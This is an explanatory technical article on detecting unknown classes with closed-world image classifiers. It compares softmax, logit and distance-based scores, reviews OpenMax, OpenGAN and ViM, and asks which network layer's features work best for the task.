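# Which layers of a closed-world classifier to use as features for detecting unknown classes

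## How can a classifier that knows only K classes be used to detect others?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A K-way classifier has K labels on its list. Researchers also call it closed-world because it has no label for "none of these". The classes on the list are the known classes, and any other class that turns up in use is an unknown class. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits returns one of the ten digits even when it is given a letter (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*).

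A network computes its answer in layers. Each layer performs a fairly simple operation on the numbers it receives and passes on new numbers, called its activations. Engineers can use a trained network's activations, as well as its final label, to describe an image for other tasks, such as detecting unknown classes. Activations reused this way are called off-the-shelf features. For this task, a small extra computation turns the activations into a score for how familiar the input looks, and the system rejects inputs that score too low. Each layer gives a different description of the same image, so engineers have to choose which layer to use.

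### One image through a ResNet-18

ResNet-18 is a small member of a family of networks. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the family. Its version for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, learned 1,000 classes from 1.28 million images.

The input is a crop of 224 × 224 pixels, each with three colour values. The first layer is a convolution, which slides 64 small filters over the image and records how strongly the patch at each position matches each filter. A pooling step then shrinks the resulting maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Eight residual blocks follow, in four stages of two. Each block applies two further convolutions to its input x to get F(x), adds x to get F(x) + x, and sets negative values to zero. From one stage to the next, the maps halve in height and width and double in number.

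| Point in the network | Shape of the activations | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 × 224 × 224 | 150,528 |
| After stage 1 | 64 × 56 × 56 | 200,704 |
| After stage 2 | 128 × 28 × 28 | 100,352 |
| After stage 3 | 256 × 14 × 14 | 50,176 |
| After stage 4 | 512 × 7 × 7 | 25,088 |
| After averaging (h) | 512 | 512 |
| Class scores (z) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

After stage 4 the network holds 512 maps of 7 × 7 positions. It averages each map over its 49 positions, which leaves a vector h of 512 numbers. An entry of h measures how strongly one learned pattern is present across the image as a whole, and no longer where it is. The last layer is linear (engineers also say "fully connected") and computes

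z = Wh + b

where W has one row of 512 weights for each class and b has one constant for each class. The entries of z are the logits, the raw class scores. The "18" in the name, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, counts the convolutions on the main path and this one linear layer; the averaging has no weights and does not count.

Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

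pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Whether softmax counts as part of the network is a matter of convention. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, the version that many engineers download, the network outputs z and users apply softmax separately. This choice affects how layers are named.

### Why softmax always names a known class

Every pⱼ is positive and the K of them add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K. It always belongs to a known class, because the formula has no term for anything else. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that the network spreads probability thinly over all the classes for only a small fraction of unknown inputs, so a low maximum identifies few of them. In one of their examples, the network classified a picture of rocks as baseball. They also tested "fooling" images, artificial patterns that networks assign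 to a known class with near certainty, though no person would recognise them as that class.

Part of the problem is that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the extra factor cancels between numerator and denominator. The probabilities therefore measure how far one class is ahead of the others, but not whether the evidence for that class is strong.

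### The recipe for reuse

Most of the methods that matter here follow the same four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run images through it and read the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a score on those activations, using images of the known classes. Some scores need no fitting.
4. Set a threshold, for example the value that accepts 95% of held-out known images.

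van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, write the resulting rule compactly. The system returns the class k* if the score γ* is at least the threshold θ, and otherwise returns "unknown". In most such methods k* is simply the class with the largest logit, so the extra machinery leaves the network's choice among known classes alone and only decides whether to let it stand.

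The procedure uses no images from unknown classes. An operator who follows it therefore knows roughly how many known images the system will reject, but not how many unknown ones it will accept.

This approach also fails when known and unknown images lie in the same region of the feature space, because no score computed from those features can then separate them, as van den Bergh and colleagues point out. Their remark concerns the features of one particular layer, however. Two images that coincide at the end of a network may have been far apart in an earlier layer, so it is worth asking which layers to use.

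### Five scores

For each score below, a higher value means a more familiar input.

| Score | Formula | Fitted on known-class data |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | maxⱼ pⱼ | nothing |
| Maximum logit | maxⱼ zⱼ | nothing |
| Energy score | log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) | nothing |
| Nearest-neighbour | −minᵢ ‖h − hᵢ‖ | a stored feature vector hᵢ for each training image i |
| Mahalanobis | −minⱼ (h − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μⱼ) | class means μⱼ and a shared covariance S |

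Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the MSP in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They warned that the probability is misleading as a measure of confidence when viewed in isolation, since wrong answers often have high values too. It can still be useful for ranking, because an average unknown image may score high but lower than an average known one. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called it a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

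The maximum logit skips softmax and so keeps the overall level of the scores. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, is similar. (The formula in the table is the negative of the energy, so that a high score means a familiar input.) It is always at least the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log K. The logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, so an equal rise in both leaves the MSP unchanged.

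That common level is often informative. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that the maximum logit and the energy score tended to do best across their standard benchmarks, and that known images had longer feature vectors than unknown ones. However, the PostMax method is based on the opposite observation, made on large datasets, that unknown images have longer vectors.

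The other two scores measure distance. Nearest-neighbour compares the new image with every stored training image and keeps the smallest distance; common variants use the k-th smallest, or first scale all vectors to length 1. The Mahalanobis score summarises each class by its mean μⱼ and measures how far h is from the closest one. It does not treat all directions alike. The covariance matrix

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ(yᵢ)) (hᵢ − μ(yᵢ))ᵀ

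where yᵢ is the label of training image i and N the number of training images, records how widely known images scatter around their own class mean. Multiplying by S⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in a direction where known images scatter widely anyway.

The first three scores are defined only on the logits. Distances are defined in any vector space, so an engineer can compute them at h, after stage 2, or at any other layer. The choice of layer therefore mostly concerns distance-based scores.

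### A small example

Suppose a network has two classes, cat and dog, and a feature vector h of two numbers. For simplicity, W is the identity matrix and b is zero, so z = h. The class means are (6, 2) for cats and (2, 6) for dogs, and the shared covariance has variances 1 and 0.5 with no correlation. A new photograph of a cat gives h = (7, 3). A photograph of a fox, which belongs to neither class, gives h = (4, 0).

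The MSP for the cat is exp(7) / (exp(7) + exp(3)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.982. For the fox it is exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(0)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.982. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the cat logit leads by 4 in both cases, so no threshold on the MSP can accept one photograph and reject the other.

Now the Mahalanobis score. The cat's squared distance to the cat mean is (7 − 6)²/1 + (3 − 2)²/0.5 = 3, and to the dog mean it is 43. The fox is at (4 − 6)²/1 + (0 − 2)²/0.5 = 12 from the cat mean and 76 from the dog mean. The scores are therefore −3 and −12, and a threshold of −6 gets both right. (The maximum logit, 7 against 4, would also have worked.)

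These numbers are made up to show a weakness of softmax, and it is easy to make up others where the Mahalanobis distance fails. For example, a fox whose features fell exactly on (6, 2) would get a perfect Mahalanobis score.

### Measuring success

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn known image scores higher than a randomly drawn unknown one, with ties counting half. Suppose three known images score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three unknown images score 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30. The known image scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.80 against 0.85 and 0.60 against 0.85, so the AUROC is 0.78. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

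AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. FPR95 is the share of unknown images the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so lower is better. With only three known images, accepting 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold is 0.60. One in three unknown images passes that threshold, so FPR95 is 33%.

Neither measure accounts for whether the accepted images were labelled correctly, but the open-set classification rate (OSCR) does. At each threshold, it plots the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown images that it accepts. If the network mislabelled the known image at 0.80, that image would no longer count, the other two would be ranked correctly in five of the nine pairs, and the area under the OSCR curve would be 5/9, or 0.56. The area can never exceed the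 network's accuracy on known classes, here 2/3. For the ResNet-18 that PyTorch distributes, which labels 69.8% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, the ceiling would be 0.698 however good the detector.

The measures can differ widely. On an easy ImageNet task, van den Bergh and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 95.3% with the MSP but an area under the OSCR curve of only 75.6%. Most of that difference came from the network's errors in classifying the known classes, on which its accuracy was 77.4%. Bisgin and colleagues warn that many researchers report "OSCR" as a single number without saying how they computed it.

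### What counts as unknown

Two research communities work on this problem under different names. In open-set recognition, a system must label images of known classes correctly and reject images of unknown classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the wider task of flagging any input unlike the training data, and it usually ignores the labels. Open-set studies tend to train on some classes of a dataset and test on others, while OOD studies test on different datasets, such as house numbers or textures for a network trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10.

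Test images can differ from training images in two ways. In semantic shift, new classes appear. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images look different, for example because they are blurred, or drawn instead of photographed. Wang and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in P(X) but not in P(C | X), where X is the image and C is its class, and semantic shift as the reverse. Their definition of semantic shift is an idealisation, because pictures of a new animal nearly always change P(X) too. Many OOD benchmarks mix the two shifts. Photographs from the Places dataset differ from ImageNet's in both their classes and their general look, so a detector that scores well on them may be detecting either difference.

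Rejecting a blurred photograph of a dog is an error in open-set recognition if dogs are a known class, but it may be right for a system meant to flag all unusual input. A detector can therefore improve by one standard while getting worse by the other.

Unknown classes also vary in how closely they resemble the known ones. For a network trained on dog breeds, a wolf is a near unknown and a teapot a far one, though there is no agreed line between near and far. Bisgin and colleagues use three divisions of ImageNet, called P1, P2 and P3, defined partly by a hierarchy of word meanings. In P1 the known classes are dogs and the unknown classes are far from them, while in P2 and P3 the known and unknown classes are closer. On a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, van den Bergh and colleagues measured an AUROC for the MSP of 95.3% on P1, 80.1% on P2 and 86.4% on P3. Near unknowns are clearly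 harder to detect, but closeness of meaning alone does not determine the difficulty, since P2 has the lowest figure even though P3 is supposed to be the hardest. Using the maximum logit instead of the MSP raised the AUROC by 7.7 points on P2 but only 1.3 on P3, so knowing which score does better on one task does little to predict the size of the gap on another.

### OpenMax and the word "penultimate"

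OpenMax, the method of Bendale and Boult, was the founding attempt to give a deep network an "unknown" output, and it is also the source of a lasting muddle about layers. It works like this:

1. For each known class, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network labelled correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure how far those same images are from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in the experiments).
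3. For a new image, take the highest-scoring classes. For each, use the fitted curve to judge how abnormal the image's distance from the class mean is, and reduce the class's score accordingly.
4. Give the total amount removed to a new class, "unknown", and apply softmax to all K + 1 scores.

OpenMax rejects an image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low. Bendale and Boult tested this on 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 15,000 images from 360 categories the network had never learned, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax correctly labelled or rejected 3,450 more of these 80,000 images than a threshold on softmax did. However, the procedure they describe for choosing its settings uses some unknown examples, in the form of a sample of open-set images.

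OpenMax uses activations from what its paper calls the "penultimate layer", meaning the last but one, but later papers disagree about which layer that was. *OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) describes OpenMax as fitting logits, whereas *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) describes it as using only the deep features that come before the logits. Terrance Boult is an author of both *COSTARR* and the OpenMax paper.

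In the original paper, Bendale and Boult use "penultimate layer" to mean the logits. They define it as "the fully connected layer before SoftMax, e.g., FC8". In AlexNet, the network they used, FC8 is the eighth and last layer with weights. It outputs 1,000 values for each crop of the image, one per ImageNet class, and the paper's first equation feeds these values straight into softmax. The paper's reasoning also depends on having one activation per class. A picture of a hammerhead shark should raise the scores for great white sharks and whales as well, so a fooling image that raises only the hammerhead score will be far from the usual pattern.

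So OpenGAN describes the 2016 paper correctly and COSTARR does not. The confusion arises because the penultimate layer is the logits if softmax counts as the final layer, as in the account of OpenMax in *DeepStreamCE* (2020), but h if the linear layer counts as final, as PyTorch's code can suggest. The 2017 paper *Adversarial Robustness* described OpenMax as working on "deep features of the penultimate layer", which could mean either. By 2024 Bisgin and colleagues were computing the class means from h and attributing that choice to the original paper, and van den Bergh and colleagues also run OpenMax on h.

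There are now effectively two methods called OpenMax, and a published OpenMax result may come from either layer. Anyone comparing layers has to check which one the experimenters used, because the term "penultimate" is ambiguous. From here on, "pre-logit features" means h, the input vector to the last linear layer, and "logits" means z, its output vector. An "earlier" or "intermediate" layer is any layer before the one that produces h.

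## Why did the layer before the logits become the usual choice?

Most methods that use a layer before the logits use only the last one, the pre-logit vector h. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran 20 post-hoc methods under common conditions, and by their descriptions only two use intermediate layers. The standard nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores would work on any layer, but in this benchmark both use h. The reasons for preferring h are mostly practical, and some are stronger than others.

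### The practical reasons

In a ResNet-18, h is far shorter than the unaveraged maps of any stage, so methods that store their training data as features need much less memory with h. A nearest-neighbour score for ImageNet requires storing 1.28 million vectors. At four bytes per number, these vectors take 2.6 gigabytes for h, 128 gigabytes for the stage 4 maps and about a terabyte for the stage 1 maps.

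But h is short only because the network averages each map down to one number, and an engineer can do the same after any stage. Wanting a short vector is therefore a good reason to average the maps, but not to prefer the last stage. PyTorch3D's *resnet feature extractor*, code for reading features from these networks, lists the widths of the four stages of a ResNet-18 as 64, 128, 256 and 512, so an averaged vector from stage 1 would be an eighth as long as h. In a ResNet-50 the widths run from 256 to 2,048, and h is again the longest of the four.

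A better reason for using h is that it is already averaged. The last linear layer receives only these averages, so training has to put into them whatever the network needs to tell the classes apart. Training does not require this of the average of a stage 1 map, because the next layer processes that map position by position. Averaging also merges 3,136 positions into one number after stage 1, compared with 49 after stage 4. Simply averaging an earlier layer may therefore make it look worse than it is.

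Convenience is the easiest reason to confirm. In Open Metric Learning's *Source code for oml.models.resnet.extractor*, one assignment replaces the last linear layer with the identity, which returns its input unchanged, so the network outputs h instead of z. Engineers who work this way can also benefit from other people's progress in classification by swapping in a more accurate network whenever someone trains one. This often improves detection. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that a classifier's accuracy on its known classes correlates strongly with its ability to reject unknown ones. But Zhang and colleagues saw no clear gain in detection from two transformers, a newer type of network, even though their accuracy on ImageNet was about five points above a ResNet-50's. Swapping networks also replaces the earlier layers, so any gain isn't specific to h.

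The remaining reason is geometric. Because the last layer is linear, a network can label images correctly only if flat boundaries separate the classes in the space of h. A method that describes each class by a centre or a bell-shaped cloud therefore starts from vectors that the network has already separated by class. The network's accuracy on test images measures how well it has separated them. For the networks that Zhang and colleagues used, accuracy was 95.1% on CIFAR-10 but 76.2% on ImageNet, so almost a quarter of the ImageNet test images lay on the wrong side of a boundary.

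These boundaries also separate known classes only from one another, so an unknown image can lie deep inside the region of a known class. Linear separability makes h a sensible place to fit a class model, but that model can still detect unknowns poorly. Using the same networks trained on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues obtained an AUROC for near unknowns of 58.7% with the Mahalanobis score on h and 80.3% with the MSP, which needs only the logits. Both figures are averages over three training runs.

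### A statistical model on 50 numbers

Kong and Ramanan built on these conveniences twice, in a lightweight statistical pipeline and then in OpenGAN. In the supplement to the OpenGAN paper, Kong and Ramanan describe the earlier pipeline as follows:

1. Pool the activations of each training image into 512 numbers, by taking the average or the maximum of each map.
2. Reduce the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training vectors vary most and keeps only the coordinates along those.
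3. Divide each vector by its length, so that all vectors have length 1. This is L2 normalization.
4. Fit a statistical model to the vectors of the known classes, and reject a new image if the model finds it improbable.

For the last step they considered class centres, nearest neighbours and Gaussian mixtures, among others. A Gaussian mixture with five components gives a vector v the density

p(v) = π₁N(v; m₁, S₁) + … + π₅N(v; m₅, S₅)

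where each N is a bell-shaped cloud with its own mean m and covariance S, and the weights π add up to 1. A class can then have several typical appearances, for example cars from the front and cars from the side. With one component per class, equal weights and a covariance that all classes share, ranking images by their best class density gives the same order as the Mahalanobis score.

The pooling and the PCA keep the covariances manageable. A covariance matrix has one row and one column for every entry of v. With the unpooled stage 4 maps of a ResNet-18, each component's matrix would have 25,088² = 629,407,744 entries and take up 2.5 gigabytes. With v reduced to 50 numbers, it has 50² = 2,500 entries, about 250,000 times fewer. Pooling accounts for a factor of 49² = 2,401, and PCA for the remaining factor of about 105.

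Kong and Ramanan put the whole model at about 33,000 numbers, or 128 kilobytes. Counting the parameters gives the same figure. PCA needs 512 × 50 = 25,600 weights, plus 512 averages to subtract from the input. A symmetric 50 × 50 matrix has 1,275 distinct entries, so each mixture component needs 1,275 numbers for its covariance, 50 for its mean and one for its weight. Five components need 6,630 numbers, which brings the total to 32,742. Most of these belong to the PCA, which all classes can share, so a separate mixture for each of 19 classes raises the total to 594 kilobytes. The segmentation network they had in mind takes up more than 250 megabytes.

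A smaller covariance matrix also needs less data. The Gaussian density uses the inverse of this matrix, and a covariance fitted to n images has rank at most n − 1, so 500 images of one class are too few in 512 dimensions but enough in 50. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) instead ignores correlations between features when fitting a Gaussian to each class, so each class needs only one mean and one variance per feature.

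Kong and Ramanan report that reducing the features from 512 numbers to 50 with PCA did not hurt performance. This may not hold for every kind of unknown, because PCA discards the directions in which known images vary little, and an unknown image may differ from known ones in those directions. ViM, a method in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, adds to the logits a measure of how much of h lies outside the main directions of the training data. On ImageNet, ViM did better than the maximum logit on far unknowns (92.7% against 89.6%) but worse on near ones (72.1% against 76.5%). L2 normalization also discards information, because it removes the length of the vector, which Wang, Vaze and Han found useful. Kong and Ramanan nevertheless call normalization crucial for their pipeline.

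### OpenGAN

OpenGAN replaces the mixture with a small neural network. The paper was influential and received an honorable mention for best paper at ICCV 2021, one of the main computer-vision conferences. Kong and Ramanan started from two older ideas, each with a weakness.

One idea is to collect images of other things, called outliers, and train a binary classifier to tell them from known images. The classifier tends to learn its particular training outliers and miss different ones. The other idea is to train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on known classes only. A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that turns random numbers into fake examples and a discriminator that learns to distinguish fake from real. The discriminator's output can then serve as a familiarity score, but GAN training is unstable and the scores had been poor.

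Kong and Ramanan combined the two. Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x comes from a known class, and G(z) a fake that the generator makes from random numbers z. (Here z is noise, not the logits.) The discriminator tries to maximise, and the generator to minimise,

E[log D(x)] over known examples + λₒ E[log(1 − D(x))] over real outliers + λ_G E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] over fakes

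The discriminator raises the value of the formula by giving known examples a high D and outliers and fakes a low D. The generator affects only the last term, which it lowers by making fakes that the discriminator scores as known. The weight on outliers is λₒ, and the weight on fakes is λ_G. If λ_G = 0, the formula reduces to the binary classifier. If λₒ = 0, it is an ordinary GAN, which Kong and Ramanan call OpenGAN-0.

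For a fixed generator, a little calculus gives the best possible discriminator:

D*(x) = p_known(x) / (p_known(x) + λₒ p_outlier(x) + λ_G p_fake(x))

where each p is the density of that kind of example at x. The fakes are useful where they fill regions that the real outliers leave empty, since D* would otherwise be close to 1 there even if known examples were rare. But a perfect generator would ruin the detector. If the fakes had exactly the distribution of the known examples and there were no outliers, D* would equal 1/(1 + λ_G) everywhere and would distinguish nothing.

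All this works on any kind of x, including raw images, but Kong and Ramanan considered the most important step to be using the vector h from the frozen classifier as x. The generator then has to imitate 512 numbers instead of an image. The discriminator is tiny by current standards, with about 434,000 weights in five linear layers, whose output sizes are 512, 256, 128, 64 and 1. Kong and Ramanan report that the feature version takes up about 2 megabytes. In the pixel version, the discriminator takes up about 11 megabytes and the generator another 14.

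They tested OpenGAN in three settings. In Setup-I they divided the classes of a single dataset, such as CIFAR-10 or the house numbers of SVHN, into known and unknown classes. In Setup-II the known classes were all 200 classes of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and the unknown images came from other datasets. This setting tests whether a detector trained on outliers from one source recognises outliers from another. They used a ResNet-18 in both settings.

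In Setup-III, Kong and Ramanan classified single pixels instead of whole images. Cityscapes is a dataset of street scenes in which people have labelled each pixel as road, car, person and so on. Its benchmark covers 19 classes and excludes pixels that show anything else, such as bridges, caravans and guard rails. Kong and Ramanan used the excluded pixels as unknowns. Their classifier, HRNet, computes 720 features for each pixel just before its 19 class scores. They trained on 2,965 images, selected models on 10 more and tested on 500.

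The unknown pixels in the Cityscapes test images mostly show the same sorts of objects as the unknown pixels in training, so a detector can do well by recognising things it has already seen. Kong and Ramanan were aware of this, and point to a clothes shop that the detector flagged in one test image. They report searching the training images by hand and finding no shop like it.

### Features against pixels

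The cleanest evidence comes from the nearest-neighbour score, because it involves no training that could go well or badly. Kong and Ramanan ran it on both raw pixels and features in Setup-I. With features, the AUROC rose from 53.4% to 88.8% on SVHN and from 52.8% to 69.2% on TinyImageNet. Distances between raw images were hardly better than chance. This makes sense, since two photographs of the same digit can differ at nearly every pixel if the lighting changes or the digit moves slightly.

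Features helped the binary classifier even more. Averaged over the combinations of training and test outliers in Setup-II, its AUROC was 63.4% on pixels and 91.8% on features. Without the four much easier cases in which both sets of outliers came from the same dataset, the averages were 51.2% and 89.3%. The classifier therefore learned almost nothing from pixels that carried over to a new kind of outlier, but most of what it learned from features did carry over.

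A table in the Kong and Ramanan supplement gives the AUROC on the 500 Cityscapes test images for different amounts of outlier data.

| Training images that supplied unknown pixels | OpenGAN on features | OpenGAN on raw pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| 100 | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| 500 | 89.0% | 70.5% |
| 2,900 | 88.5% | 74.6% |

The feature version did better with 10 images than the pixel version did with 2,900. It reached 89.1% with about 200 images and did not improve with more.

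Features were not always clearly better than pixels. On CIFAR-10 in Setup-I, OpenGAN-0 scored about the same on pixels (97.1%) and features (97.3%). Features alone were also not enough on Cityscapes, where OpenGAN-0 on HRNet features reached 70.9%, slightly below plain softmax at 72.1%. Clearly beating softmax required training on real unknown pixels.

All of these experiments compare features with pixels, and they leave little doubt that a trained network's features are usually the better basis for detection. They don't show which layer's features to use, because h was the only layer tested. A nearest-neighbour score on averaged stage 3 maps might have beaten pixels by as much or more.

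### What the paper reports about other layers

Kong and Ramanan mention other layers in three places, and the statements are hard to reconcile at first sight. In the main text, they write that features from other layers "also apply" but that they did not explore them. In the supplement, they write that they tried other layers of HRNet and saw no significant difference in performance, but they don't name the layers or give any figures. Later in the supplement, when describing the statistical pipeline, they call it "crucial" to analyse features from intermediate layers, arguing that logits and softmax may be too invariant, meaning that they respond alike to different images.

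Much of the conflict comes from the word "intermediate" in that last passage. Kong and Ramanan's example is the 512 × 7 × 7 output of stage 4 of a ResNet-18, which they pool into 512 numbers. The network's next step is to average that output over its 49 positions, so average pooling gives h itself. (Max pooling gives a different vector from the same maps.) The passage is therefore an argument for going back one step from the logits, and it has no bearing on stages 1 to 3.

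Kong and Ramanan's plots fit this reading. They took a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet and plotted known and unknown test images with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a flat page so that neighbours stay close together. Known and unknown images mix when plotted from the logits, separate better when plotted from h, and separate better still when h is L2-normalized. But t-SNE can distort distances, and the plots don't show error rates. For numerical results, Kong and Ramanan refer readers to their earlier paper on the pipeline.

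The remark about HRNet is therefore the only direct comparison of h with other layers in the OpenGAN paper. It is too vague to be strong evidence, and it comes from a network that labels pixels, which has to keep fine spatial detail to the end and may differ from an image classifier in this respect. Still, it weakly suggests that h was convenient but not necessary.

### Real outliers in the validation set

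The main objection to OpenGAN's results concerns how Kong and Ramanan chose which version of the discriminator to keep. A GAN's discriminator improves and deteriorates unpredictably during training, and engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. Across 50 passes through the training data, Kong and Ramanan found that the best detectors were intermediate checkpoints and that longer training did not reliably help. They also tried to pick a good checkpoint using only the generator's fakes, but how well a checkpoint separated fakes from real examples did not correlate with how well it separated unknown classes from known ones. They concluded that choosing a checkpoint requires a validation set with real unknown examples.

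So even OpenGAN-0, which sees no outliers in training, depends on them to select a checkpoint. (One could also choose a layer with such a validation set, with the same drawback.) In Setup-I the problem is worse, because Kong and Ramanan reported the AUROC on the same validation set they had used to select the checkpoint. The best of 50 fluctuating scores will overstate performance even if no checkpoint is better than the rest. This affects the 97.1% and 97.3% on CIFAR-10, but not the nearest-neighbour results, which involve no checkpoints.

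Zhang and colleagues say that training or tuning a method on test outliers leads to overoptimistic results, and they name OpenGAN among the methods developed this way. The criticism is fair for Setup-I but less so for Cityscapes, where Kong and Ramanan selected models on 10 images and tested them on 500 others, and where validation and test results agreed well. Still, the unknown pixels in both sets came from the same dataset of street scenes. An operator who doesn't know what the unknowns will look like can't collect such a representative sample.

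Zhang and colleagues then ran OpenGAN under stricter rules that allowed validation outliers only from classes that do not occur among the test outliers. For CIFAR-10, the validation outliers were 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that they had removed from the test data. They grouped OpenGAN with the methods that use no outliers in training, so its results are best compared with those of OpenGAN-0. The table shows AUROC averaged over three training runs, with the MSP on the same classifiers for comparison. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

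| Known classes | OpenGAN, near unknowns | OpenGAN, far unknowns | MSP, near unknowns | MSP, far unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.7% | 54.6% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 67.9% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 59.8% | 73.2% | 83.3% | 90.1% |

OpenGAN did worse than the simplest baseline in every column, and on CIFAR-10 it was barely better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues report no result for the full ImageNet and say the method would need substantial changes to work there.

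Checkpoint selection explains only part of the gap between 97.3% in the original paper and 53.7% in the benchmark. The original experiment used only some of the CIFAR-10 classes as known and took its unknowns from the rest, while the benchmark used all ten as known and took its unknowns from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The benchmark's version of the method may also have trained less well than the original. Its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points for far unknowns on CIFAR-10, an instability that Kong and Ramanan had warned about.

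On the same CIFAR-10 classifiers, Zhang and colleagues obtained 90.6% for near unknowns and 93.0% for far ones using nearest-neighbour distances on h. The features therefore contained enough information to separate most unknown images from known ones, but the trained discriminator did not use it.

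## What is lost between the pre-logit features and the logits?

A single linear layer, z = Wh + b, maps the pre-logit features h to the logits z, so we can use linear algebra to work out exactly what it removes. What it removes depends mainly on the number of classes and the number of features.

### Invisible directions

Suppose a network has three features and two classes, b is zero, and the rows of W are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A known image gives h = (5, 0, 0) and an unknown image gives h = (5, 0, 6). Both images have the logits (5, 0) because each row of W multiplies the third feature by zero, so no score computed from the logits can distinguish them. Their feature vectors are 6 apart, so a nearest-neighbour score on h could separate them.

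A direction v in feature space is invisible in the logits if Wv = 0. With D features and K classes, at least D − K independent directions are invisible, since each row of W makes at most one more direction visible.

| Features | Classes | Invisible directions |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20 | at least 492 |
| 2,048 | 1,000 | at least 1,048 |
| 768 | 1,000 | possibly none |

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features for 1,000 classes, so its features can change in some directions without changing the logits. For the same 1,000 classes, ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, has 768 features and ResNet-18 has 512, so these two models may have no such directions.

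Training does not directly affect the invisible part of h. The usual loss pushes h along Wᵀ(y − p), where p holds the softmax probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. That vector is a weighted sum of the rows of W, and an invisible direction is perpendicular to every row. The invisible part is therefore a by-product of the earlier layers. An invisible direction can help detection only if known images vary little along it. If the third feature ranged from −10 to 10 across known images, a value of 6 would not suggest an unknown class.

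The argument is weaker with 768 features and 1,000 classes. If W maps no direction of h to zero, anyone who knows W and b can solve for h from the logits, so the logits have lost no information. Even the Mahalanobis score would be the same on z as on h (using a pseudo-inverse, because the covariance matrix of the logits has no ordinary inverse). But W may shrink some directions almost to zero, and the usual logit scores reduce the 1,000 logits to their maximum or something close to it. If a score on h beats the maximum logit on such a network, the improvement may come from the choice of score rather than the choice of layer.

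A small experiment with gas sensors shows that even a few features can be useful. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) tests a network that recognises plant diseases by the gases they give off, holding out one of six classes at a time. A Mahalanobis distance on a layer of five units gave an AUROC of 97.1%, better than the same network's softmax and every other method in the comparison. With five features for five known classes, there is little room for feature directions that don't affect the logits.

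### ViM: scoring what the main directions leave out

In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the information that is lost in the logits. They shifted the origin of the feature space to remove the effect of b. After this shift, an older score, NuSA (null space analysis), divides the length of the visible part of h by the length of h. In the small example, the score is 1 for the known image and 5/√61 ≈ 0.64 for the unknown one. On BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet, NuSA reached an AUROC of 95.5% for photographs of textures, while the best score based on logits or softmax reached 86.9%.

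ViM looks for unusual directions in the training data instead of in W:

1. Find the D directions in which the training features are largest overall. Together they form the principal space.
2. For a new image, take the part of h outside the principal space. The length of this part is the residual, r.
3. Multiply r by a constant α, which makes the average of αr over training images equal to their average maximum logit.
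4. Treat αr as the logit of an extra class, apply softmax to all K + 1 values, and reject the image if the extra class has a high probability.

This ranks images in the same order as αr − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), so ViM is effectively the energy score with a correction for the residual. Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for BiT, which has 2,048 features, leaving 1,048 directions for the residual. For ViT-B/16, they set D to 512, leaving 256 directions.

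ViM can therefore measure a residual even when W has no invisible directions. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the residual as information that the projection to the logits loses. That is plausible for BiT, but for ViT-B/16 the logits may still contain all of that information.

The ViM paper gives the following AUROCs for BiT. The iNaturalist images here are photographs of plants, and OpenImage-O is a varied set of images that people checked by hand for ImageNet classes.

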